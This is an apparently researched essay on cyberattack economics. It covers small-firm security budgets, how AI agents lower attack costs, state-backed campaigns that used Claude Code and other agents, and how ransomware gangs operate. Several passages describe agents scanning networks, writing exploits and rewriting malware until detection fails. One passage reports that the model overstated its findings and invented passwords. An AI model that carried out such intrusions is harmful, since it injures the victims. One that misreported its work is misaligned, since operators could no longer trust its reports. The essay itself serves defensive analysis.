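Only 34% of all businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, up from 32% a year earlier. Two-factor login spread faster, with the share of micro businesses that required it rising from 35% to 43%. Among large businesses, 90% did. The share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%.

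Very small firms rarely have a security specialist. DSIT's researchers spoke to the person most responsible for security at each business, and in micro businesses only 3% of those people had an IT job. More than half were owners, chief executives or other senior managers. Small and medium firms are more likely than large ones to hire an outside provider, which lets them share specialists with the provider's other clients.

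Some firms are short of money. A small health and social care business told the researchers that "we can't just say okay well here's 18 grand" for new computers. But firms also go without protection for other reasons. When DSIT asked uninsured businesses why they had no cyber insurance, 39% said they had not known about it, 34% said it was not a budget priority, and only 19% said it was too expensive.

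Spending may now be rising. In an IDC survey of 2,210 small and medium businesses in eight markets, 60% expected to spend more on security over the next 12 months, SecurityBrief UK reported. Yet only 13% of micro businesses and 21% of small ones described their approach as proactive, compared with 48% of medium ones.

### Why low spending made sense

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (August 2025), Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone explained why small firms spend little on security. Before AI agents, an attack needed skilled people at many stages, from choosing a target to moving through its network. Vulnerable firms far outnumbered the people able and willing to attack them, partly because software companies pay well for the same skills and partly because the threat of arrest deterred some people. A poorly protected firm could therefore expect attackers to overlook it, and a year without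 a serious attack gave its managers no reason to raise the security budget.

Murphy and Stone infer the shortage of attackers from indirect evidence. For example, the ransomware gang Conti advertised jobs that required considerable training, which suggests it could have attacked more victims with more staff.

The British figures support their account for serious intrusions, but not for attacks in general. Some 42% of micro businesses noticed a breach or attack, so attackers were not ignoring them. But most of these incidents were phishing, and only 3% of all businesses suffered a cyber crime other than phishing. The typical business put the cost of its worst incident at £0. Among micro and small businesses, the cost was only £4,000 even at the 95th percentile. DSIT cautions that a survey of this size can miss the rare, very expensive cases.

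Small Canadian firms also spent little on recovery, about C$300 million in 2023, according to Statistics Canada. That is about C$1,800 per firm, compared with C$15,000 for prevention and detection. Recovery might have cost much more without the prevention, and these figures exclude lost sales. Still, they do not suggest that the average small firm was spending far too little.

An average can hide large losses at individual firms. The Canadian Press' *New era of cybercrime leaves small businesses vulnerable to sophisticated attacks* (2026) describes how fraudsters stole $36,070 from Abtron, an eight-person electrical business in Ontario. They joined the firm's email conversation with a longtime supplier, using an address with one extra letter, and asked for payments to a different bank account. The firm made five payments over nearly two months. The trick needs very little computing, although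 the article presents the case as part of a wave of AI-fuelled crime. A phone call to the supplier about the new account would probably have stopped it.

### How AI makes smaller firms worth attacking

A criminal gains from an attack only if the expected payment exceeds the cost:

chance of being paid × size of payment > cost of the attack

Suppose a gang gets paid by one in twenty of the small firms it attacks. If each attack takes a skilled person 20 hours at $100 an hour, the gang spends $40,000 per payment, so it loses money on firms that would pay less than that. If an AI agent does the same work for $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's better-defended network, the smallest worthwhile payment falls to $3,360, which puts many more firms at risk.

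People may still have to choose victims and negotiate with them. If that takes $500 of someone's time per attack, the smallest worthwhile payment is about $13,400. Halving the price of computing would then lower that minimum only to about $11,700, because most of the cost is labour.

Murphy and Stone describe two other ways AI could increase the number of attacks. It can guide people who lack technical skills, so more people can attack. It could also make culprits harder to identify, by writing new tools for each attack and removing the habits that investigators use to recognise a group, so fewer criminals would fear arrest.

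They also expect attackers to exploit newly announced flaws faster, which would increase the risk to firms that install updates slowly. Slow updating was already dangerous before AI. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack two months before it began, yet WannaCry still hit hundreds of thousands of computers. One of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious published flaws within hours, giving it only the flaws' public descriptions and the history of changes to the code.

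### Evidence for the forecast

In 2025, Murphy and Stone had to assume that models would keep improving and that criminals would be able to use them. Models have since improved a great deal, and attackers in the exploit_agent operation turned patches into exploits automatically, so these two parts of the argument no longer depend on forecasts.

The evidence on identifying culprits is mixed, since Google found clues in exploit_agent's code but did not name the group behind it.

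By the end of 2025, the British data did not show a large rise in serious attacks on small firms, the step that matters most to them. The share of businesses that noticed any breach or attack was 43%, the same as a year earlier, and the share that suffered a ransomware attack fell from 3% to 1%. But DSIT's researchers finished their interviews months before Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate range, so the survey cannot show any effect of the 2026 models.

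More recent reports do describe a surge. Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that incident-response firms, which help victims contain and recover from intrusions, have been turning clients away as AI-powered attacks increase. The Israeli firm Sygnia reached full capacity on 29 October after receiving calls from an Asian client, an American ransomware victim, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) notes that not all security companies agree they are struggling to keep up.

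The surge is weak evidence about small firms, because businesses that can afford a specialist response team are probably larger than average. The News International also reports that the surge left ransomware gangs overloaded. If so, gangs still need people for part of the work, and a gang with more victims than it can handle has reason to deal with the richest first. Some small firms would then still escape attention because they can pay less.

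### How much a firm should spend

The standard way to calculate a security budget comes from Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. In symbols, it chooses the budget z that maximises

(v − s) × L − z

Here v is the chance of a breach with no extra spending, s is the chance after spending z, and L is the loss from a breach. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. For two broad classes of formula that fit this assumption, they proved that the best budget is never more than about 37% of the expected loss, v × L. (The exact fraction is 1/e, where e is about 2.718.)

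The 37% figure is a ceiling, and the best budget may be much lower. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), mathematicians later showed that the ceiling also holds for many other formulas, but researchers found some for which the best budget can exceed it.

To see how a rising threat changes the budget, suppose a serious break-in would cost a small firm $200,000, and half of all serious attacks would succeed if it spent nothing on security. Suppose also that the first $1,000 of spending halves an attacker's chance of success, and that later spending helps less, according to this formula:

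chance that an attack succeeds = 50% ÷ (1 + budget ÷ $1,000)

The best budget is then √($1,000 × expected loss) − $1,000, or zero if that is negative.

| Yearly chance of a serious attack | Expected loss with no security | 37% ceiling | Best budget | Yearly chance of a break-in at that budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $1,000 | $370 | $0 | 0.5% |
| 4% | $4,000 | $1,470 | $1,000 | 1% |
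| 16% | $16,000 | $5,890 | $3,000 | 2% |
| 25% | $25,000 | $9,200 | $4,000 | 2.5% |

When the yearly chance of an attack is 1%, the firm is right to spend nothing. If the chance rises to 16% and it still spends nothing, it can expect to lose $16,000 a year. Spending $3,000 would cut the expected loss to $4,000, for a total of $7,000. But even a firm that chooses the best budget suffers break-ins four times as often at 16% as at 1%, because preventing more of them would cost more than it would save.

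AI can also change how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose attackers' tools improve so much that halving the risk takes $4,000 instead of $1,000. A firm facing a 4% chance of attack would do best to spend nothing. If AI instead cut the cost of defence to a quarter, a firm facing a 16% chance of attack could reduce its spending from $3,000 to $1,750 and still halve its risk of a break-in to 1%.

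For the same reason, it doesn't always make sense to spend more on a more vulnerable system. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of a company with several databases, each of which would cost it $100 million if breached. The company should spend $4 million on a database with a 60% chance of a breach but only $3 million on one with an 80% chance, because the example assumes that the first few improvements work especially well on the weakest system.

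In practice, a small firm has little way to estimate its chance of attack. The model also treats that chance as fixed, although criminals may avoid well-protected firms. Better security can therefore be worth more to a firm than the table shows, but some of the benefit may come from diverting criminals to other firms.

### Losses that fall on customers

A firm that follows the rule exactly can still spend too little from society's point of view, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose the break-in from the example would also cost the firm's customers $250,000. At a 4% chance of attack, the firm's best budget is still $1,000, but it would be $2,000 if the firm counted its customers' losses too.

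Murphy and Stone list several such losses. Thieves can use stolen passwords to enter other accounts, sell card numbers and impersonate the victims. DSIT found that 14% of British businesses held personal data that they had not protected by encryption, anonymisation or similar means. Attacks can also affect people who never dealt with the firm. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led drivers across the South to panic-buy petrol.

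To make firms take these losses into account, Murphy and Stone would let people sue a firm that loses their data after failing to take reasonable precautions. They doubt this would change how the smallest firms behave, because those firms may not know the law or may have too little at stake in a lawsuit. For firms without security staff, they recommend that governments provide or subsidise security audits. An audit would identify some of a firm's weaknesses, but the firm would still need someone to fix them.

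### Waiting until the threat is clear

A firm unsure how likely it is to be attacked might prefer to wait for clear evidence before spending more. Murphy and Stone take this objection seriously, since a breach may cost the firm less than preventing it would have. But they give two reasons against waiting, apart from the harm to customers.

One is that many firms would look for help at the same time and find too few specialists. The autumn surge suggests this is already happening to some victims. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security workers are also dealing with a flood of newly found flaws and false alarms.

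The other reason is that improvements can take years. Their main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. An audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of its systems, but Equifax had done neither by March 2017, when the makers of a program it used announced a serious flaw. Its staff patched most systems within days but missed an old one. Intruders got in through that system in May and went unnoticed for 76 days. They stole records on about 148 million Americans.

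An eight-person firm can list its computers in an afternoon and turn on two-factor login without a modernisation programme, so Equifax is a poor guide to its situation. The delay is more dangerous for medium firms with old or custom-built systems. A very small firm that uses only standard online software may be safer in this respect, because the supplier installs the patches.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to help defenders too, by writing fixes, keeping track of a firm's machines and spotting unusual activity on its network. Small firms benefit from faster fixes through their suppliers. Tracking and monitoring are harder to share, because someone has to adapt them to each firm's network, and running a model continuously could be expensive. The outside providers that most small and medium British firms already use could do some of this work for many clients.

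Many small firms can afford the computing for a one-off test. If the average small Canadian firm ran ten AI attacks on its own network at $168 each, it would use about 15% of its security budget. A business that spends A$500 a year on security could pay for only about two attacks. It would probably do better to spend the time on two-factor login, automatic updates and a rule that staff must phone suppliers before changing their bank details.

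## What state-backed hacking costs

A criminal who attacks a small firm has to earn back the cost of the attack, but a state doesn't. The argument's fourth premise, which builds on this difference, is that state-backed attackers can and do pay for large amounts of computing. Few people outside the intelligence services know what states spend on it. The public evidence about money comes from a few leaks and court documents, while the evidence about computing comes mostly from companies that caught hackers using AI.

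### A contractor and an agency

The best evidence on prices comes from the leaked internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the country's police and intelligence services. Someone posted the files on the code-sharing site GitHub on 16 February 2024. They included contracts with public agencies, lists of targets and years of employees' chats, according to The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China’s commercial hacking industry*. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. But two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, and John Hultquist of Google's Mandiant told reporters he had "every reason to believe" the data was authentic, the Star Tribune reported.

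A year later, American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. The US Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* alleges that i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that its customers included at least 43 bureaus of China's police and security ministries. No court has tested these claims. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington suggested they were a "smear".

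The US Department of Justice also says i-Soon took in tens of millions of dollars and at times had more than 100 employees. Its hacking lasted from about 2016 to 2023. If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million over those eight years, the company took in roughly $2.5 million to $11 million a year. With a staff of 100, that would be $25,000 to $110,000 per employee each year, which had to cover salaries, equipment, rent and any profit.

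i-Soon does not look like a rich organisation. Hotham and Teng (2024) found screenshots of an employee arguing with a supervisor over salaries. The company also fell behind on payments to Chengdu 404, a rival hacking firm, which eventually sued it over a software contract, according to Value the Markets' *Behind the doors of a Chinese hacking company, a sordid culture*.

An elite agency spends far more. GENIE, a US National Security Agency project for breaking into foreign networks, cost $652 million, according to secret budget documents that Edward Snowden leaked and The Washington Post reported on in 2013. The agency expected GENIE to control at least 85,000 machines by the end of 2013, an average of about $7,700 per machine. It also set aside $25 million to buy software flaws from private sellers. These figures are old, and the cost per machine varies widely between, say, a neglected router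 and a foreign ministry's mail server.

Either organisation could afford AI agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's better-defended network cost $168. At that rate, i-Soon's lowest price for one inbox would pay for 59 runs, and GENIE's budget would pay for 3.9 million. The premise is therefore right that states can pay for the computing, but i-Soon, which had trouble paying its bills, and many criminal gangs could pay for it too.

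A contractor, unlike the state behind it, also loses money when it spends more on a hack than a buyer will pay for the data. i-Soon sometimes broke into a system on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data to a government bureau. If it had spent $20,000 on an inbox for which no bureau would pay more than $10,000, it would have lost money, as a ransomware gang does when it overspends on a victim. Many of China's hackers face this limit. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, told KrebsOnSecurity (*New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace*, 2024) that the government's demand for particular targets drives a competitive market of independent contractors.

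### The GTG-1002 campaign

State-backed groups were experimenting with language models by June 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency team documented Russian malware that requested commands from a language model as it ran. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) treat such cases as precursors to what Anthropic discovered in September 2025.

Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts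 as it found them and warning the organisations affected.

The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A human operator entered a target, and Claude divided the work into small tasks for several copies of itself. Some copies scanned the target's network and looked for flaws. Others wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines or searched databases. The system recorded its progress, so an attack could stop and resume days later.

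Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps: moving from scanning to a break-in, using stolen passwords to go deeper into the network, and the choice of which data to take.

| Job | Claude's working time | Operator's working time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a flaw and using it to get in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
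| Copying a database and sorting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the longest jobs also took the most human attention, Claude worked 18 to 30 times as long as the operator. One person could then, in principle, supervise around 20 jobs at once.

The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented things, such as passwords that did not work. Newer models may waste less of an attacker's time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In 2025, bug bounty programs, which pay for reports of flaws, received many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, but curl now receives more reports of real flaws than it did before AI.

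GTG-1002 rented a commercial model, so it did not need a state's data centre. It also developed little malware. It relied mostly on free, standard security-testing tools, and its programmers mainly worked on connecting them to Claude.

Anthropic did not publish the group's computing bill, but other prices give a sense of scale. AISI paid about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, models that came out after the campaign. At that price, ten runs against each of 30 targets would cost $25,500, an amount i-Soon might have charged for a single inbox.

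Anthropic called the operation "well-resourced", and its account suggests that people were an important part of those resources. After the first break-ins produced the intelligence the group wanted, it apparently handed its access to other teams, which could stay in the networks for longer. A lone criminal with the same Claude subscription would not have other teams to take over the access.

Almost all public information about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in persuading defenders to use AI. Outside researchers objected at the time that an operation needing this much human work was hardly autonomous, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. That objection matters less to the question of cost, because even a partly automated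 campaign shows how little computing power a state-backed group may need to buy.

### Later campaigns

The attack on Taiwan's government that became public in August 2026 took place in July. Dream, an Israeli security company, found an online archive of 1,395 files that it says was the attackers' workspace. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes the 12 waves of attacks that Dream reconstructed from these files. They took place over about four days, with up to eight agents working in parallel, each on its own target or technique. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. According to Tom's Hardware, they also scanned the nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

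Eight agents running nonstop for four days would work 768 hours in total. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour on AISI's network. At that rate, computing for the campaign would have cost about $8,400, or roughly $100 per account. i-Soon charged at least $10,000 for an inbox. This comparison overstates the saving, because i-Soon's price also covered labour and profit, and access to an account does not always include its email. The hackers' actual costs are unknown because Dream could not tell which model they used.

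The attackers did not pay for the software that ran their agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, because both are free. But making such a system work takes careful adjustment, according to Dream's report, as quoted by CyberScoop. Taiwan's digital ministry likewise found a mix of manual work and AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The ministry traced the attacks overseas but did not name China, and Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. The details therefore rest on one company's account, and the attackers' link to a state is suspected but not confirmed.

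The evidence for a state link is stronger in a Russian case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A group the company calls GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly governments, armed forces and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments regard as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. This group too used Claude, although it is closer to an elite agency than to a struggling contractor.

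GTG-20006 had its agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until it was no longer recognised. Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing a way to detect each new tool, which forced the attackers' programmers to build another. If agents can rebuild the tool instead, the attacker pays for some tokens, while defenders must again find a way to detect it.

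Another campaign mixed American and Chinese models. In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io found victims' source code, attack scripts and operators' logs on 13 servers at four Hong Kong hosting companies. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks on government* (2026) reports that the hackers used Claude Code and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4-Pro against governments in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan and against financial firms on several continents.

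Some groups still use AI mainly as a programming aid. The hackers behind SilkParasite, a nearly year-long campaign against Central Asian governments, used AI while developing malware but got into networks by emailing booby-trapped Office documents (Greig, 2026, *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*). A state that can get in by email has little reason to pay for a long search for software flaws.

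The newest case involves far harder targets. On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to enter several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks at the CIA and FBI. Artex can automate attacks and move quickly from one organisation to another, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) also includes the Department of Agriculture among the agencies suspected of being breached. China routinely denies such accusations. The amount of computing power Artex used is not public.

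None of these cases supports the claim that states already spend heavily on computing for attacks, but they all involve hackers who got caught. Anthropic can see groups that use Claude, while Dream and Hunt.io found files that the attackers had failed to hide. An intelligence service running its own model in its own data centre would be much harder to spot, so a state could be spending hundreds of millions of dollars this way without leaving such evidence. Breaking into a town hall might take only $168, so a state would more plausibly spend such sums on finding flaws in very secure software.

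### What a state has besides computing

Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) points out that state hackers had the advantage long before AI. But Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals.

Its most striking example is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. For a month, this one person used Claude entirely through access keys stolen from other customers, who paid for the computing. At least 14 of the 42 organisations that the activist tracked as targets suffered a break-in. The state-backed group GTG-1002 had broken into only a handful of its 30 targets.

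The two success rates are not directly comparable, because the activist worked at least half a year later, when better models were available, and political parties are probably easier to break into than major technology companies. But the case shows that one person with no money for computing can now run the kind of campaign that used to require a team.

Another advantage states keep is patience. In August 2026, US officials exposed a hacking group called QTFY, which they say worked for Nanjing Xinjiuwei, a company with 17 employees whose customers included China's military and its Ministry of State Security. The hacking had gone on since 2018, according to CTV News' *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more*. Over that time the group built a database from nearly a decade of internet scans. When someone discovers a new flaw, the hackers can look up which organisations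 have the affected equipment, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). A criminal could collect the same data but would find it harder to wait years for the benefit.

Much of the equipment QTFY depended on belonged to others. The group hid its traffic by sending it through hijacked internet-connected devices, and bought subscriptions to a commercial Chinese service to carry the traffic home. Like GTG-1002's rented model, these arrangements let a small team work on a large scale without spending much on machines.

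State-backed hackers also have legal protection at home. Some criminals do too, but a state's own employees get it as part of their job. The ten people charged in the i-Soon case, including two police officers, were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. By contrast, in September 2026 Australian police arrested two suspected members of TeamPCP, a group accused of tampering with widely used software.

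Another advantage is access to software flaws that nobody has fixed. i-Soon boasted of a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", and China's police ministry showed companies how to exploit software, according to leaked chats described by Value the Markets. AI could make such a collection less valuable. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007, whose operators included two undergraduates, used AI agents to search network equipment software for flaws. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may not work, but few students would have a budget like the $25 million that the American agency had for buying flaws in 2013.

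Finally, a state can use stolen information that a criminal cannot sell. A list of a ministry's employees may be worth little on a criminal market, but an intelligence service can use it to choose whom to recruit or watch. To do so, the service needs people who understand the material, and more computing power alone does not provide them.

### Why states attack hospitals, towns and small firms

No public count shows how often states target ordinary defenders. The American announcement about i-Soon describes 15 victims, including federal agencies, newspapers, religious groups, a university and four Asian foreign ministries. None is a hospital, town or ordinary business. But prosecutors chose these examples to make a case, and the leaked i-Soon files also showed hospitals in Taiwan among the victims, according to CTV News.

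Some of the 15 may have had no better protection than a small firm. One was a Texas organisation founded by a prominent critic of the Chinese government, and another was a New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party. A small organisation that a state regards as an enemy has more reason to fear state-backed hackers than a rural clinic of the same size.

Hospitals appear on several lists of targets. QTFY's customers pursued hospitals, power companies and defence contractors, and GTG-10007's roughly 50 targets included healthcare organisations, schools or education companies, and retailers. AsiaOne reports that Taiwan's security bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese attacks a day in 2025 on key infrastructure, from hospitals to banks. A count that large almost certainly includes failed automated probes, so it is a poor measure of how often China seriously tried to break into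 a hospital.

The usual motive is espionage. Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* quotes Nikita Shah, a security analyst at a Washington think tank, as saying that QTFY's long campaign and data thefts suggested "classic espionage". A hospital's medical records could be useful to a spy if they cover officials, soldiers or dissidents. Most rural hospitals would have few such patients, but one near a military base might have many.

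States also break into infrastructure to prepare for war. In 2023, American officials began accusing China of entering water plants, power companies and military transport networks so that it could disrupt any US response to an invasion of Taiwan. China denied the accusation. When an attacker is preparing for war, a target's location may matter more than its size or wealth. An attacker planning to delay troops would have good reason to break into a small utility if it supplies the port those troops would use.

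Iran has attacked American water utilities, and Uren notes that most of the country's 50,000 community water systems serve fewer than 10,000 people. After the recent attacks, CISA advised utilities to take the targeted devices off the public internet, turn on passwords and restrict who could connect remotely. An attacker who finds a control device online without a password hardly needs AI, let alone more computing than the utility can afford. CISA's measures hardly require them either, but many utilities have nobody with the time and skill to make even these changes.

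Attackers may also break into a small firm to reach someone else. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It redirected guests' connections to its own servers and tried to infect the devices of people with ties to Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. The Wi-Fi companies had little that a Russian spy would want apart from access to their customers. Similarly, groups such as QTFY hijack poorly protected routers and cameras to hide where an attack comes from, and the owners may never notice.

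North Korea attacks for money as well. In July 2024, American prosecutors charged a man they described as a North Korean military hacker with taking part in ransomware attacks on American hospitals. They said his group spent the ransoms on further intrusions into defence companies, technology firms and governments. A state that steals to raise money has the same reason as a criminal gang to spend less on an attack than it expects to collect.

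For the other motives, the main limit has been skilled people's time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that human hackers can manage only so many intrusions at once, which forces even well-resourced groups to be selective. Suppose a government bureau has $750,000 to spend on inboxes. At i-Soon's top price of $75,000 each, it can buy ten, and will probably choose ministers before hospital administrators. If AI cuts the price by 80%, the same budget buys 50, and some of the extra 40 may belong to people the bureau would have ignored before.

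Analysts also have to read what the hackers steal, and their time is too limited to use on most hospitals' email. GTG-1002 had Claude do some of this work by sorting stolen data by its intelligence value before a person looked at it. If that works well enough, a state could search the data of thousands of ordinary organisations for the few records it wants, without spending much on any one of them.

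## Ransomware as a business

Unlike a state, a ransomware gang has to pay for all its attacks, including the failed ones, from the ransoms it collects. Researchers can estimate how much a gang can spend because cryptocurrency payments leave public records and gangs' internal files sometimes leak.

### How gangs divide the work

An initial access broker breaks into networks and sells access to them. An operator writes the ransomware and runs the website where the gang threatens to publish stolen files. Affiliates use the operator's software to attack victims and give the operator a share of any ransom. Attackers who work without an operator, called "lone wolves", accounted for 6% of the cases that Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, handled in the third quarter of 2026.

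In May 2026, someone leaked internal chats from The Gentlemen, then the second most active ransomware gang. Its administrator, known as zeta88, built the software, ran the servers and assigned targets to groups of two or three people, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026). Members bought some of their access to victims' networks from brokers and got the rest by guessing passwords or exploiting known flaws in firewalls and other network equipment.

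Affiliates keep 90% of each ransom, an offer that quickly attracted talented hackers, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. According to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), affiliates negotiate with victims and collect the money in their own cryptocurrency wallets, and the administrator, zeta88, receives the other 10%. In one leaked negotiation, the gang asked for $250,000 and settled for $190,000. The administrator would receive $19,000 of that, and three affiliates splitting the rest equally would get $57,000 each.

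The arrangement depends on people who have reason to cheat each other. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that one affiliate of The Gentlemen ran a separate leak site while extorting about two dozen victims, to withhold money from the operator.

The Gentlemen chose victims by what they might pay. KELA found that members looked up companies' revenue but also considered how much harm an interruption would do. One member explained that a utility with $20 million in revenue could be a better target than a manufacturer with $200 million, because an interruption would put the utility under more pressure. By the same reasoning, a hospital or a town's emergency service can be worth attacking even if it has little money.

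### What gangs spend

The leaked chats mention only modest expenses. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) traced four payments of around $1,000 each from zeta88's wallet to freelancers. The only identified recipient, an affiliate called Kunder, received about $1,400. A tool for disabling one leading security product cost about $5,000. Another member built a powerful computer for guessing passwords.

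Kunder's account at a cryptocurrency exchange received about $229,000 between September 2025 and May 2026. If most of that came from ransoms, the gang paid little in advance and a lot after a successful attack. An affiliate whose attacks all fail works for free and costs the operator almost nothing.

The Gentlemen spent little on AI. They used GPT and Claude to write negotiation messages in English, and one member suggested renting graphics chips to run an uncensored model that could sort through stolen data. The administrator said he had used AI to build a control panel in three days, though he had to correct its work. Another member complained that AI gave him useless advice. Ransom-ISAC found no sign that AI had carried out any of the intrusions. However, the chats end in April 2026 and cover only 66 of the gang's more than 400 known victims.

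Silent Ransom Group, another gang whose chats leaked, spends its money on people and doesn't need a large computing budget. It steals files from law firms by deceiving staff over the phone or by sending impostors into their offices. Martin (2026) reported in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* that the gang's costs included forgers and a $3,200 printer for fake identity cards, and that its leader estimated only one recruit in ten was usable. The gang allegedly collected $207 million from 27 firms in six months, an average of almost $8 million per firm, according to Paganini (2026) in *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*. Nobody has verified the total, although the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis linked some of the leaked payment addresses to known extortions.

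The gang Cl0p has invested in a way people usually associate with states. It bought secret flaws in file-transfer software, used them to steal data from the software's users, and demanded money from each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) uses the cases Coveware handled to estimate the results.

| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
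| --- | --- | --- |
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded |

The Accellion exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. If Cl0p paid $300,000 and 25 victims paid a ransom, an average of $12,000 each would have covered the purchase. If 2.5% of the 2,500 victims in the MOVEit campaign paid, Cl0p would have received about 62 payments, so the larger number of victims more than made up for the lower payment rate. After Cleo, buying another exploit on the same terms became hard to justify. Cl0p tried again in 2025 with a flaw in Oracle's business software, and those victims were among the least willing to negotiate in any of its campaigns. A spy agency using the same exploit would have succeeded once it had the files, whether or not the victims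 paid.

### Ransom income and payment rates

Ransomware gangs received about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, according to Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). The number of victims they claimed on their websites rose by 50%. Only 28% of victims paid, possibly the lowest share on record.

The fall in income may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. Chainalysis first estimated 2024 payments at $813 million and later raised the figure to $892 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. It expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed $900 million. Still, total payments did not grow nearly as fast as claimed attacks.

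The 28% figure also needs some caution. Chainalysis's earlier payment rates were 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024 (Computing, *Ransomware payments at record low*). A fall of 36 points in one year, after falls of seven or eight, may partly reflect a change in which victims the researchers could count. But other sources also find that most victims refuse to pay. Nearly 80% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment (Coveware, 2026, *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*). The security company GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations in the same quarter, and just under 21% of the clients paid, down from 50% a year earlier (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*).

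Victims are more likely to pay when they cannot use their files. In the security company Sophos' survey *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom. The share was 45% in healthcare and 72% in state and local government, the highest of any sector. A town that cannot do without its systems is therefore more likely to pay a gang than the overall rate suggests.

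Victims have become less willing to pay gangs not to release stolen data, because paying does not remove their legal duty to report the theft and gangs often keep the data anyway. When police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that only 15% of the company's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything. More victims can also recover without the gang's help. Two-thirds of the Sophos respondents with encrypted data restored it from backups, up from 54% a year earlier.

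### How large a typical ransom is

Estimates of the median payment, which half of paying victims exceed, differ by a factor of 13.

| Source and period | Median payment | Payments covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | $59,556 | Cryptocurrency payments it links to ransomware |
| Coveware, April–June 2026 | $150,000 | Payments by its clients |
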